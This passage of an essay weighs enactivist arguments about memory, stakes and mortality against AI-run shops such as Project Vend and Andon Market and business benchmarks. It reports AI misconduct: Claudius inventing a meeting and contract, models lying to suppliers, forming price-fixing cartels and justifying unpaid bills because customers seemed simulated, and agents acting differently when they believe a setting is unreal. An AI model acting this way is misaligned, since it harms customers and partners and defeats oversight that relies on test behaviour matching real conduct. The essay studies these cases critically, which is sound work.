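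If all outside messages stopped, an agent with a reminder tool could set a new reminder each time it woke and continue for as long as the harness ran. Its activity would then depend on its own earlier outputs and a timer in its harness. If the harness is part of the agent, the timer is as internal to it as a body clock is to an animal. Claudius and Cash kept each other going overnight in a similar way, with no customer involved. In this limited sense, a software agent can keep its own activity going, even if it accomplishes nothing.

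But the chain of reminders breaks if the agent wakes once and fails to set the next one. No call comes, and the agent's activity ends. Its model can't detect this, because that would take another call. An animal doesn't have to remember to stay alive between actions, since its heart and lungs keep working while it does nothing else, and hunger will prompt it to act again.

The agent also has little control over whether the chain continues. At one point, Claude tried to quit the radio station it was running. Andon Labs kept it on the air with automated messages of encouragement. According to The Decoder, Claude took these to come from an authority and became defiant.

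## Testing for statelessness: whether the agent's past shapes what it does next

The model's weights are the same each time the harness calls it, so earlier events in the shop can affect the agent's next action only through the text that the harness supplies. On the embodied view, this separates software from a living creature. Ten years of practice change a potter's hands and habits, so she can centre a lump of clay on the wheel without looking up how, whereas answering ten thousand customers doesn't change the model.

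Engineers call a program stateless if it carries nothing over from one session to the next. Real customers have memories, which counters the original complaint that the digital world keeps no past. It is harder to show that the agent keeps a past too. As with the wrong price in the mug shop, the test is whether an earlier case changes how the agent handles a later one, without anyone prompting it.

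### Where the past of an agent survives

Suppose the café owner's forty mugs finally arrive, two of them chipped. The agent refunds £18 and promises to double-wrap her next order. For the rest of the day, the whole conversation is in the context window. But even a window of about a million tokens can fill up (lethain, 2025, *Building an internal agent*), and in this case the summary that replaces the older material leaves out the promise. A month later, the record of what happened is split across several places.

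| Place | What it holds a month later | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | Recent messages and any notes that the harness has added | Everything older that no note or summary covers |
| The agent's notes | "Refunded café for 2 chipped mugs" | The promise |
| Business records | An £18 refund on a dated order | The reason for it |
| The café owner's memory and inbox | The chipped mugs and the promise | Little that matters to her |
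| The model's weights | What the model learned in training | The whole episode |

If she orders again, the agent will wrap the mugs as usual unless she mentions the promise, and she may reasonably conclude that the shop broke it.

History can get lost whenever it moves from one of these places to another. The model may leave the important part out of a note or write down something false. Later, the harness or the model may fail to bring the note back into the context window when it is needed. Claudius had a tool for keeping notes, but Anthropic still listed learning and memory among the substantial challenges of the first phase.

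### Why the model itself stays the same

When a harness calls a model, the computer reads the weights but does not alter them. Changing them takes a separate training run, in which engineers supply examples and a measure of success. A company usually serves the same weights to many customers, so training on a lesson from the mug shop would also change an agent working for a law firm, unless the shop had its own copy. Someone would also have to decide which experiences count as lessons. Claudius's customers presumably liked discounts, so training it on their approval could have made it even more generous.

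The models in these shops changed only because the operators replaced them. Anthropic twice gave Claudius a newer version of Claude, but says it didn't train a new model to be a shopkeeper. NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* reproduces a post in which Andon Labs says Luna was running Claude Opus 4.8 when it dismissed a worker, not the Sonnet 4.6 of earlier reports. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Luna was running Claude Fable 5 by July. Andon Labs replaced the model, which makes the agent's decisions, while the shop kept its accounts, staff and customers.

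Software doesn't have to have fixed weights, as Chen and Chen's news recommender shows. But engineers often have to fix agents built on language models by hand. In *Why Most AI Breaks in the Real World*, Latimer (2026) describes engineers who respond to an agent's mistakes by rewriting its prompts, which grow longer and more fragile until the fix for one fault causes another. He recommends a memory system that stores an agent's experiences and lets it reflect on them, but he co-wrote the paper proposing one, so he isn't a neutral judge.

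No published account of these shops describes a model whose weights changed because of what happened there. The shops can therefore show how an agent uses records of its past, but not what it would do if its experience changed the model.

### Discount codes that came back

An Anthropic employee once asked Claudius why it offered a 25% discount to Anthropic staff when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point. After further discussion, it announced a plan to simplify its prices and end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

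The announcement may have dropped out of Claudius's context window with no useful note to replace it, or Claudius may still have had the plan in context and given in to the next person who asked. The published excerpts don't show which happened.

The second phase gives some evidence that memory was not the whole problem. Discounts fell by about 80% after Seymour Cash, an agent running on the same model, took charge of Claudius to enforce discipline. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. This fits Anthropic's suspicion that the generosity came from training.

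If so, Claudius's generosity was something like a habit, but Claudius had acquired it before the shop existed, and the shop's losses did not weaken it. A person who swears off sweets and then relapses is also giving in to an old habit, but she formed hers by eating sweets.

### The blue blazer and the invented meeting

On the afternoon of March 31, 2025, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, though nobody of that name worked there. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight, it claimed to have signed its contract with the company in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning, it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that a language model can't wear clothes,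 Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

Claudius then worked out that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes described a meeting, which never took place, where the security team told it that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was a person. Claudius gave the staff this explanation and went back to running the shop.

Claudius's record of its past clearly shaped its behaviour in this episode, although much of that record was false. A model's earlier statements become part of the text that it continues. Once that text included a claim that Claudius had signed a contract in person, an offer to deliver drinks in person was consistent with it. The invented meeting may have ended the episode through the same process, by reconciling Claudius's claims with the staff's objections. This is only a plausible explanation, since Anthropic doesn't know how Claudius recovered.

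People also invent memories that make sense of their behaviour, so a false memory doesn't by itself distinguish software from people. However, the episode shows a difference between records and habits. A note about an invented meeting looks the same as a note about a real one and can have the same effect on what the model does next. Habits are harder to fake, because writing down that you can ride a bicycle doesn't give you the skill.

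### The forgotten handbook

Andon Labs announced on August 14, 2026 that Luna had dismissed a worker, but the dismissal seems to have happened earlier, because News Anyway describes a July incident as coming after it. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human* describes the logs in detail. Luna had written an employee handbook under which three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a formal written warning, and further lateness could lead to shorter hours or dismissal. Luna revised the handbook at least once. According to the magazine SUCCESS, it did so after reviewing security footage and finding an employee on their phone during a slow hour.

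One employee then began arriving late almost every day, and once opened the shop 68 minutes late while working alone on a Sunday. Luna excused every incident. When the employee told Luna they expected to arrive at 10:45, Luna replied that this was no problem because the shop was always quiet then. The employee clocked in at 11:08. TechFeed, a Japanese summary of a report by The Decoder, adds that Luna formally logged only six of the 17 late arrivals.

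Any one of these replies would be reasonable from a manager dealing with a first offence, but together they made a bad policy. A human manager would notice the pattern without the handbook, because by the tenth late arrival she would probably be annoyed. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Andon Labs says that the handbook "disappeared" from Luna's memory, though Luna found it when the company asked it to search. IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts* reports that the company calls poor memory one of the biggest causes of Luna's mistakes, because information sometimes falls out of its working context.

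Memory explains only part of the failure, however. After finding the handbook, Luna stopped excusing the lateness and proposed a documented verbal warning, noting that there was "no prior formal step on file". It recommended dismissal only after an Andon Labs manager told it that people had already held formal conversations with the worker, and asked it to consider whether the shop was really the right place for them. Petersson conceded that the manager's question was leading, according to Profile's *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека* (2026), a Russian article on the case.

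The Next Web reports that Luna itself had issued progressive warnings for months, which is hard to reconcile with its message about an empty file. If the report is right, Luna had lost track of both its policy and its own warnings. If people at Andon Labs had given the warnings instead, nobody had recorded them where Luna would find them.

The dismissal doesn't seem to have made Luna stricter. In the July incident, an employee told Luna that they would be half an hour late, then went silent and opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna logged this as "no issue". A human manager who had recently dismissed someone for lateness would probably have asked what happened. But this is a single case, and an easygoing manager might have let it pass because the employee had at least sent a message.

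News Anyway also reports that Andon Labs replayed the dismissal scenario with seven leading models, and the company says most would have made the same decision. Andon Labs could run this comparison because the history behind the decision was text that any model could read. Luna's decision was therefore like one a new manager might make on her first day after reading a personnel file.

### What customers and staff remember

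The people around these agents remembered the past better than the agents did. The agent's options came to depend on earlier events, such as the joke request that led to the metal cubes. Another employee suggested taking pre-orders, and Claudius launched a service called Custom Concierge. Customers also learned Claudius's weaknesses. Anthropic says they stopped pressing for discounts largely because they moved on to other tricks.

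A worker who had been at Andon Market since it opened told Pirate Wires (*the first human fired by ai*, 2026) that it was the easiest job he had ever had, and described Luna, the store's AI manager, as "a damn near non-entity". The worker who kept arriving late may have come to see Luna the same way after a few excused mornings, but their account isn't public. Luna's leniency may also have weakened its own rule, which counted only unexcused late arrivals. By the time Luna found the handbook, the worker could have argued that Luna had excused every one of theirs.

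Luna's commitments also accumulate. *On Running a Real Business* reports that within 13 days of the opening, Luna had arranged consignment deals, in which a shop sells goods on behalf of their owners, and started a book club. The page calls this "learning by doing". The suppliers and the book club's members will expect something of the shop next month whether or not Luna's notes mention them. So Luna's past has consequences, but learning would require Luna to act differently because of it, and the handling of lateness is evidence against that.

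### Whether written records can do the work of habit

In the first phase of Project Vend, Claudius answered requests for new products with low prices and optimistic delivery times. In the second, Anthropic's prompts made it check both with its research tools before replying. Its prices and delivery times went up but became more realistic. Anthropic counts this among its most effective changes and describes such procedures as a kind of institutional memory. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* also gives the procedures more credit than the supervising agent, but it relies on Anthropic's report. No controlled comparison shows how much the procedures achieved alone.

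Anthropic thinks Cash was of little help partly because it shared many of Claudius's blind spots. The checking procedure, by contrast, came from people who had watched the first phase go wrong.

Luna's handbook also contained a sensible procedure, but Luna had to look for it, and a message from a late employee didn't prompt it to. In its prompts, Anthropic told Claudius to check whenever a request came in. The new inventory system worked similarly, because it always showed Claudius what each item had cost.

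A written record can partly replace habit. A habit affects a person even when she doesn't remember she has it, and a rule can affect an agent in the same way if the harness presents it at the right moment. For example, Luna's harness could add the attendance record and the relevant page of the handbook to every message about lateness. The weak influence of an agent's past is therefore at least partly a result of its harness, and a better harness could strengthen it without changing the model.

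An enactivist can reply that Anthropic did the learning in phase two. Its staff noticed the mistakes and wrote the procedure, whereas a habit grows out of the activity of the person who has it. This objection fairly describes Project Vend, but it needn't apply to every agent. Luna wrote its own handbook, although only after someone asked whether the shop had basic workplace rules. If an agent wrote a rule after a loss and set up its harness to bring up the rule in similar cases, its own past would have changed how it usually acts. No agent in either shop clearly did this.

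Rules also tend to cover less than habits. A shopkeeper who has been cheated several times may become suspicious of tricks she has never seen before, even if she can't explain why. Claudius's new procedure covered only prices and delivery times, so it didn't help when a product engineer proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and Cash were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law, the Onion Futures Act, bans such contracts. An experienced human shopkeeper probably wouldn't have known about the law either, but might have asked why a customer wanted to make such a contract with a shop run from an office fridge.

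## Testing for stakes: who bears the loss, and whether real money changes conduct

If Claudius had bought the onions and their price had then collapsed, somebody would have lost money, but it's much less clear that Claudius would have lost anything. People who complain that a digital world puts nothing at risk for the agent mean a loss to the agent itself. Using real money in a deployment doesn't answer them unless we also know whose money it was and what happened to the agent when the money ran out.

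### Three kinds of stakes

An agent's conduct has stakes for others when it can leave other people worse off. It has stakes for the project when it can damage or end what the agent is working on, as when a shop closes. It has stakes for the agent's existence when it could end the agent itself.

In the mug shop, the wrong price had stakes for others because it left a café without mugs and could have cost the shop's owner £324. A dozen such mistakes might empty the account and make the owner close the shop, ending the project. The agent's model, harness and notes would still exist, and the owner could use the same agent to sell candles.

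For a human shopkeeper, these stakes are connected. Her shop pays for her food and rent, so a bad enough year can eventually harm her health. Few failed shopkeepers starve, because savings, relatives and state benefits usually protect them, but nobody had to set up the connection between her income and her body. A software agent's survival depends on its shop's survival only if somebody builds the system that way.

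The invoices, the mail to job seekers and the post about Shambaugh leave little doubt that a software agent's conduct can have stakes for others. Enactivists would accept that but consider it irrelevant, because a falling rock can also leave people worse off.

### Why enactivists tie caring to survival

The philosopher John Haugeland wrote in a 1979 essay on language that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He thought that following even an ordinary story draws on the reader's concern for her own life and for who she is, so a program without that concern would miss much of what the story is about.

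In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), Hans Jonas argued that living things care about their own existence because they must continually maintain it. An organism lasts only by constantly turning matter from its surroundings into its own parts.

But constant effort to persist doesn't seem to be enough for something to have a stake in what happens to it. A candle flame melts its own wax and draws in its own air, and it goes out if either process stops, but few people would say that the flame minds a draught. In a 2005 paper, Ezequiel Di Paolo added a condition, adaptivity, that would exclude the flame. A living thing can register that it is approaching the limit of what it can survive and change what it does before it gets there. Conditions can therefore be better or worse for a living thing, whereas a flame is only burning or out.

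The argument against software then has three steps:

1. Something matters to a system only if it bears on something that the system has to keep going by its own activity.
2. A system that would persist without doing anything has nothing of this kind to keep going.
3. A software agent would persist without doing anything.

It follows that nothing matters to a software agent, however much its mistakes matter to the people around it.

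Deployments provide evidence only about step 3. The other two steps are philosophical, and there are reasonable grounds for doubting step 1. Parents care about what will happen to their children after their own deaths, and some people give up their lives for a cause, so caring about something isn't always a way of staying alive. Enactivists can reply that such concerns grew out of a living thing's concern for itself. Some also count habits and social roles as precarious, because they lapse if nobody keeps them up. These replies give a plausible account of where human caring came from, but they don't show that caring could have no other source.

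### Mortality as a drift towards states without rescue

To test step 3, we need to know what it would take for an agent not to persist. Christov-Moore and colleagues give a definition that an engineer could check. In their account, an agent has sensors, a policy for choosing actions, and actuators to carry them out. In a terminal state none of these works, so the agent stays there whatever its policy would have chosen. When a program trains in episodes, an outside reset follows every terminal state. They call an agent mortal if it can enter a terminal state from which no outside reset recovers it.

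They define an agent's integrity as the extent to which it avoids such states, and its health as its chance of keeping that integrity over some period. Its vulnerability is the extent to which changes in its surroundings can reach its sensors, policy or actuators and damage its integrity.

A mortal agent, in this sense, moves towards a terminal state unless it acts to avoid that state. An animal shut in a cupboard will starve, whereas a laptop on a shelf could be smashed but isn't heading towards destruction. An investigator therefore has to ask whether a deployed agent would end if it did nothing, and whether anybody could bring it back.

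Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that a mortal agent that has to keep itself going for a long time among others will find that its own future depends on theirs, and may come to protect them. They acknowledge that such agents could also gain in the short run by restricting others. They outline a way to study this in reinforcement learning, but the idea is still a hypothesis.

### What bankruptcy would have meant for Claudius

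The threat of bankruptcy in Claudius's instructions was mostly empty. Bankruptcy is a legal procedure for dealing with a debtor's property and debts, and Claudius had neither. The drinks, the fridge and the money belonged to the people running the experiment.

If the balance had fallen below zero, those people would have had to choose whether to add money, start again with a fresh balance, or end the trial. If they had ended it, the harness would have stopped calling the model. Claude Sonnet 3.7 would have gone on answering Anthropic's other customers, and Claudius's notes would have stayed in storage until somebody deleted them.

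The operators' response to the actual losses is the best evidence of what they would have done. They kept the shop open and made the second-phase changes, which Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes as getting Claudius "back on track". Lukas Petersson later told Fortune that after six months the shop was doing so well that it had become a bit boring. He was speaking at a business conference, and Anthropic's own report is more guarded about profits, but neither account suggests that anyone considered closing the shop as a punishment for losing money.

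Anthropic replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with a better model to run the shop, and would have done so even if the shop had made a profit. So the bankruptcy instruction described, at most, a stake for the project, not for the model. The instruction also seems to have had little effect on Claudius, which kept selling metal cubes at a loss.

The accounts of such a business can also make the agent look more independent than it is. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the company's staff will place orders and restock machines at an agent's request, for a fee. Counting this fee as a cost makes the profit figure more realistic, but the money goes to the company that installed the machine and set up the agent.

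### Who paid for Andon Market and the 72-hour trial

Andon Labs' three-year lease on Andon Market comes to $270,000, nearly three times Luna's budget. At the rate of its first five months, the shop would use up its remaining $60,000 in another seven or eight months, by the spring of 2027, with about two years left on the lease. If nobody added money, Luna would have nothing to spend, and Andon Labs would still owe the rent unless the landlord released it or another tenant took over.

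So the shop can fail, and real people will bear the loss if it does. But the project has less at stake than an ordinary gift shop would. According to Observer, Petersson has said it is fine when parts of an automated business don't work, because the failures show how far away full automation is.

At the end of the seven-agent trial, the agents' own books showed that Bottleneck Labs had roughly $1,740 left of its $2,100, a loss of about 17%. Bottleneck Labs also paid about $2,800 to use the models, so the trial cost it nearly $3,200 in total. The agents' books recorded only about a ninth of that cost.

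The company bore both losses. An agent that checked its balance on the last day would have learned what it had spent on subscriptions and domain names, but not the much larger cost of running it. A self-employed person who left food and rent out of her accounts would also make her business look better than it was, but she would still have to pay for them.

### An agent that pays for its own computing

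Each agent had $300, and the average agent's use of the models cost about $400. If Bottleneck Labs had charged that use to the agents' own accounts, an agent with average costs that bought nothing else would have run out of money after about 54 of the 72 hours. With no customers, it could have lasted longer only by running less.

Sleeping would then have been a sensible way to save money, but it would also have exposed a gap in the arrangement. If the agent pays only when the harness calls the model, sleep is free, and an agent that never woke up would never run out of money. A bear, by contrast, uses up its fat even while it hibernates.

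An agent with a standing charge could not keep running indefinitely by doing nothing. If it also has to rent the server that its harness runs on, at a few dollars a day, and the server company switches the harness off when the rent stops, the agent has to earn money to stay active. If the harness also shows the model its balance, and the agent takes cheaper work, uses a smaller model or looks harder for customers as the balance falls, it has something like Di Paolo's adaptivity as well.

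Nothing about software prevents building such an agent, and step 3 of the argument is false of it in at least one sense, because it would stop operating unless it kept itself funded. The shops lack this dependence because of how their operators pay the bills, which could be changed.

One enactivist reply is that the operator set up the agent's dependence and could waive it tomorrow. This is a weak objection by itself, since infants and patients on ventilators also depend on other people's willingness to keep supplying them, and they clearly have something at stake. But an operator can remove the agent's need to pay rent, whereas other people can only meet a patient's need for oxygen or fail to meet it.

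A better reply is that the agent's earnings don't produce the agent itself. An animal turns food into muscle, skin and the gut that digests the next meal, so its activity produces the body that acts. Paying server rent keeps a machine running, and somebody else's model works on it exactly as before. The agent would be more like a tenant who must pay to stay in a building than an organism that must eat to have a body.

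If the rent payments stopped, the model and the notes would still be in storage. Anyone who paid the bill could have the harness call the model again, whereas food can't revive an animal that has starved to death. The agent would therefore fail the "no outside reset" half of Christov-Moore and colleagues' definition.

### Chen and Chen's mortal agent

Chen and Chen tried to build an agent whose words have consequences for its own continued life. They require a body, exchanges with others and precariousness, all in the same continuing individual. They call an individual precarious if the conditions it needs to continue can fail, its own actions help determine whether they do, and its later behaviour changes with its prospects.

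Hermes Agent, which loads its stored notes and a profile of its user into later sessions, is their example of a personal agent with neither a body nor precariousness. Its notes affect what it writes, but they don't limit what it can perceive or do, and the consequences don't affect them.

A shopkeeping agent is a harder case, because an empty account limits what it can do. Chen and Chen don't discuss one, but they discuss Artificial Leviathan, a simulation in which agents farm, trade, rob each other and remember the results. Losing resources there makes an agent's life harder without ending it. Chen and Chen call its embodiment and precariousness partial, which doesn't meet their conditions. Luna would probably get the same verdict, because an empty account would stop it from buying stock but not from writing emails, as long as Andon Labs kept paying for the model.

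The agent that Chen and Chen built has a health score that starts at 350 and can only fall, and its life ends when the score reaches zero. In each encounter, a simulated partner makes a request, either politely or in a businesslike way. The agent can answer and appeal for protection, answer and propose protection as a fair exchange, refuse but still appeal, or refuse in silence. Answering uses some health, appealing uses a little, and silence uses none. Each encounter also does four units of damage unless the partner agrees to protect the agent. At health *h*, each unit of damage removes 1 + (1 − *h*/350) points, which is one point at full health, one and a half at half health, and nearly two close to the end.

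To choose an action, the agent estimates how likely its current partner is to protect it after each option and how that would affect its remaining lifespan. Let *R*(*h*) be the number of further encounters that an agent with health *h* could expect if it stayed silent and unprotected. The reward for an encounter that takes health from *h* to *h*′ is *R*(*h*′) − *R*(*h*). This reward is never positive, so the agent does best by losing as few of these expected encounters as possible.

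Each agent first spent 60 encounters learning which expressions worked with which partners and requests. Chen and Chen then took 400 of these agents, in two separate groups of 200, and continued each one in three versions: one with lasting damage, one whose health the experimenters restored after every encounter, and one whose health never changed.

Choosing the expression that suited the request raised the chance of protection by about 0.3 in every version. In versions where damage occurred, it also immediately preserved about 0.3 of an encounter of the agent's expected life. The agent kept this gain into the next encounter if damage persisted, but lost all of it after a reset. Over the next 40 encounters, agents whose damage persisted lived 1.3 encounters longer in one group and 1.0 longer in the other if they took account of the partner and the phrasing than if they ignored both.

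Much of this result follows from the design. If experimenters restore an agent's health after every encounter, nothing it does in one encounter can affect its health in the next. The versions also differed in the agent's goal. Where health reset or never changed, the agent maximised a separate score for winning protection cheaply. Agents with lasting damage adjusted their choices to their health slightly more than the others did, but either the lasting damage or the different goal could have caused this. Chen and Chen acknowledge that they tested only one configuration, with scripted partners and a body that consists of a single number.

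The study is more useful for distinguishing between being damaged and having something at stake. An agent whose health is restored after every encounter can be damaged in each one without its future getting worse. Similarly, if Andon Labs refilled Luna's account at the end of each month, the shop would still have bad months, but the losses would not carry over.

Chen and Chen also wrote the reward that makes their agent prefer a longer life, so someone persuaded by Haugeland could say that the agent doesn't give a damn, any more than a thermostat does. They don't claim otherwise. They say a stronger case would be a system that produces itself and whose standards come from its own organisation, which they have not built.

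### Simulated companies and real ones

Unlike the shops, simulated businesses have a rule that ends the run when the agent fails. Project Vend, the office shop, grew out of one such simulation, Vending-Bench, and Anthropic describes it as the logical next step.

In the current version, described in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as possible from one vending machine. It pays $2 a day for the machine's location, and the run ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Suppliers may try to cheat it, deliveries may be late, and customers may demand refunds. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led the ranking with an average final balance of $15,514.70 over five runs. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make roughly $63,000, about four times as much.

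The $2 fee is a small version of the standing charge. An agent that did nothing would run out of money after 250 days, and the run would end about eleven days later. But the fee pays for the machine's location, not for running the model. Andon Labs reports that cost separately from the score, so an agent could earn a high balance in the simulation while costing more than that to run.

The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* describes CEO-Bench, a harsher test from researchers at Princeton University. An agent runs a fictional software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. The company pays its costs immediately but receives revenue later, and the agent has to infer how satisfied its customers are from cancellations and complaints. If the balance ever drops below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run ends. Most of the models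 went bankrupt, and a simple set of fixed rules, with no AI, did better than nearly all of them.

That last result suggests that business performance, good or bad, doesn't show whether an agent has stakes. The fixed rules have nothing to lose and care about nothing, yet they outperformed models that could at least describe what bankruptcy is.

In *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a real-money test that Andon Labs published in December 2026, models from three companies thought up their own businesses and tried to make a profit from the public. The businesses included Santa Picked Up, Same Day Funeral Programs and Translated by Tomorrow. All fifteen lost money, between $18 and $503 each.

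| Maker of the model | Businesses | Sales | Total loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | 11 | $1,013 | $203 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 0 | $447 | $89 |
| Google | 5 | 1 | $1,282 | $256 |

The totals and averages come from Andon Labs' figures for the individual businesses. The trial lasted about three days. SnipVote's *Make Me a Million-Bench* (2026) gives 77 hours and a starting sum of $1,000 for each business. Those two figures need some caution because they come from a pair of machine-written summaries, although the average losses in the summaries match the table.

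The tests differ in too many ways to show that models make money in simulations and lose it in reality.

| | Vending-Bench 2 | CEO-Bench | Make Me a Million-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | One vending machine | A subscription software company | Whatever the agent thought of |
| Length | 365 simulated days | 500 simulated days | About three real days |
| Money | Simulated, $500 to start | Simulated, $1 million to start | Real |
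| Customers | Part of the program | Part of the program | The public |
| Result | Best average balance $15,515 | Three models ended with more than they started with | All 15 businesses lost money |

The length alone could account for the difference. A new business usually pays for its website and advertising before anyone buys anything, so a loss after three days is normal, and a human founder might well have lost money too. The vending machine also has passing customers from the first day, and the program determines how many of them buy according to the weather, the season and the price, whereas a new website may get no visitors at all.

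The tests reward opposite behaviour. In the three-day test, an agent that spent nothing would have lost nothing and beaten all fifteen businesses. OpenAI's model came closest, with no sales and the smallest average loss. In Vending-Bench 2, an agent that did nothing would go bankrupt before autumn.

The simulations end a run for good when the agent fails, whereas Andon Market's owners can keep it open as long as they like. However, each model's score in Vending-Bench 2 is an average over five runs, and every run starts again with $500, so a bankruptcy in one run has no effect on the next. The real businesses can't get their money back this way, but the loss falls on whoever funded them.

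### What agents do when they take a setting to be simulated

A model that realizes its customers are simulated may treat them differently. Andon Labs has found signs of this in the reasoning that models write while they work. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, a post from May 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 could justify misconduct to itself when it didn't think its actions affected real people. At other times, it considered what punishments the designers might have built into the simulation. It declined to fix prices with a competitor because the plan was risky and probably against the rules. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had turned down similar schemes on ethical grounds.

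Claude Fable 5 behaved worse. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model lied to a supplier about having a lower quote from a competitor. In a version of the test where several agents compete at one location, it was the only one of three models to propose fixing prices. In other Andon Labs simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 also formed a cartel in the competitive version.

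Andon Labs later showed an example of Fable 5's reasoning in its conference slides (AI Engineer, 2026). The model considered skipping a payment, which it thought reasonable "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". On the same slide, the company concluded that models behave differently in simulation.

That conclusion is plausible, but the same model might not have paid a real customer in the same position either. The excerpts show only that a model sometimes justifies treating customers badly by saying they aren't real, and the reasoning a model writes down may not be what produced its decision. Andon Labs also chose the excerpts, and the remedy it suggests, putting agents into the real world, is what the company does.

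Real recipients don't guarantee good conduct. When the Qwen agent in the 72-hour trial considered invoicing strangers, it didn't justify the idea by supposing that they weren't real. No one ran the same trial with simulated strangers, so we can't say whether the agent would have sent them more or fewer invoices.

In the excerpts, Opus 4.8 reasoned about stakes for others when it considered whether real people would suffer, and about its score, the nearest thing it had to a project, when it considered how the simulation might respond to cheating. None of these passages concerns the end of the agent itself. That fits the enactivist's picture, but it is weak evidence, because a fear of death would be unlikely to come up in a handful of excerpts about price fixing.

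Real money is also unlikely to change an agent's conduct simply by being real. The harness gives the model its balance as text, and "$300" looks the same whether a bank or a program supplied it. Any difference in conduct has to come from the rest of the model's context, such as a working web browser, a customer who writes like a person, or an instruction stating that the money is real. A person checking her balance on a screen also sees only a number, but a low balance will affect her later in ways no one has to explain to her.

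A fair test would vary what the model believes and keep everything else the same. An experimenter could run one simulated vending business twice, telling the model that the customers are real in one run and simulated in the other. Nobody would lose any money, but the test would work only if the model believed what it was told. It would measure how believing a setting is real changes the model's conduct, which is probably as close as anyone can get to measuring the effect of real money.

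An AI agent that wrongly believes it is in a simulation can do real harm. Anthropic describes four incidents in cybersecurity tests in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. The people on the other end of those connections could lose just as much whether or not Claude knew they were there.

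## Finding what stays because the agent is software

None of the operators tried to take away people's ability to copy an agent, stop it for a week or load last month's notes, so any argument that these features are intrinsic has to rest on what a program is. The argument has to cover five features: people can copy a software agent exactly, pause it without decay, restore it from a saved state and run it on any suitable machine, and the agent doesn't produce or repair itself.

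### What follows from being a program

In *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, Kleiner (2024) explains why the same program can run on many machines. Every type of processor can carry out a fixed set of basic operations, called its instruction set. A program specifies which of these operations to carry out, in what order, and how to use the results. A program written for one instruction set will run on any processor that shares it, even if the processors differ in size and speed.

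Copying is possible because a machine that can read a program can also write it out again. Pausing works because a program runs in steps, and each step depends on the data that the last step left behind. If a machine saves the data and shuts down for a year, the next step gives the same result as it would have immediately. To restore an agent, someone runs the program from a saved copy of its earlier data. For Luna, the data would be files that take up a lot of storage: the model's weights, the harness's code, the notes and the current text in the context window.

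The claim about repair doesn't follow from the agent being software, because software can repair itself in the ordinary sense. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents that ran on the open internet for about twelve weeks with no assigned task. The agents had a limited budget, and using it up counted as death. A background process wrote code for skills that an agent lacked, or nudged a person when it couldn't. The agents also rewrote the files that described who they were and how they should act, which the harness loaded each time it woke them.

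Enactivists use "self-production" in a stronger sense, in which a system's activity makes the system itself, as a bacterium's does. A program's files remain when it does nothing, which is why people can pause it and also why it can't produce itself in this sense. An engineer could get round this only by building something larger, such as a factory where a program directs robots that make the factory's processors, power supply and replacement robots. The factory would decay without the robots' work, so it might count as producing itself, but the program would still be a set of files that someone could copy to a laptop.

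The best objection to treating pausing as a special mark of software is that living things can pause too. Some bacteria form spores that lie dormant for years and then grow again, and clinics routinely freeze human embryos. Nobody concludes that bacteria aren't alive, so the ability to pause can't be enough to rule out life. Enactivists can reply that the bacterium built the spore, including everything it needs to revive, whereas an agent's files depend on someone else's disks. That reply is reasonable, but it relies on self-production rather than pausing.

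### Differing runs and scattered records

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software running it usually chooses among the likely ones partly at random. The same model can therefore give different answers to the same message, which might suggest that nobody can really copy an agent. The Next Web reports a similar problem with Luna, which couldn't reproduce its own logo, a moon face that came out slightly different each time on the merchandise and the mural.

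Over weeks, such differences can add up. Masumori and colleagues measured how distinct their six agents were in what they wrote when nobody had messaged them. The agents were almost indistinguishable in early April. The differences between them peaked in mid-May and stayed well above their starting level into June. The six ran on four different models, which probably explains some of this. But two of them, sami and uro, ran on the same version of Claude, and sami mostly wrote essays while uro composed more than a thousand pieces of music.

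None of this prevents exact copying. A copy of a program that simulates tossing a coin is a perfect copy even if the original's next toss is heads and the copy's is tails. The random choices usually come from a generator that is also a program, so an engineer who records its starting number can often repeat the sequence. A company that rents out a model may not allow this, and small rounding differences between machines can still change an answer. These obstacles make it harder to predict what a copy will do, but the copy is still exact. If anything, copying causes more trouble when the copies behave differently, because two agents that were identical on Monday may have made conflicting promises by Friday.

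Scattered records are a better counterexample. Luna runs the shop through security cameras, email, a phone line and a card, so other companies' machines hold much of what it relies on. On the extended view, some of those records might be part of the agent, in which case its operator couldn't copy all of it.

However, this difficulty comes from who controls the records. The email provider could copy Luna's inbox, and the bank could copy its ledger, as easily as they copy any other data. But a second copy of the ledger wouldn't give Luna a second $60,000, and the copied inbox wouldn't receive the next customer's message unless somebody redirected the address. Banks and email providers recognise one holder at a time, so copying the data doesn't duplicate the right to spend the money or receive the mail.

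### When a company withdraws a model

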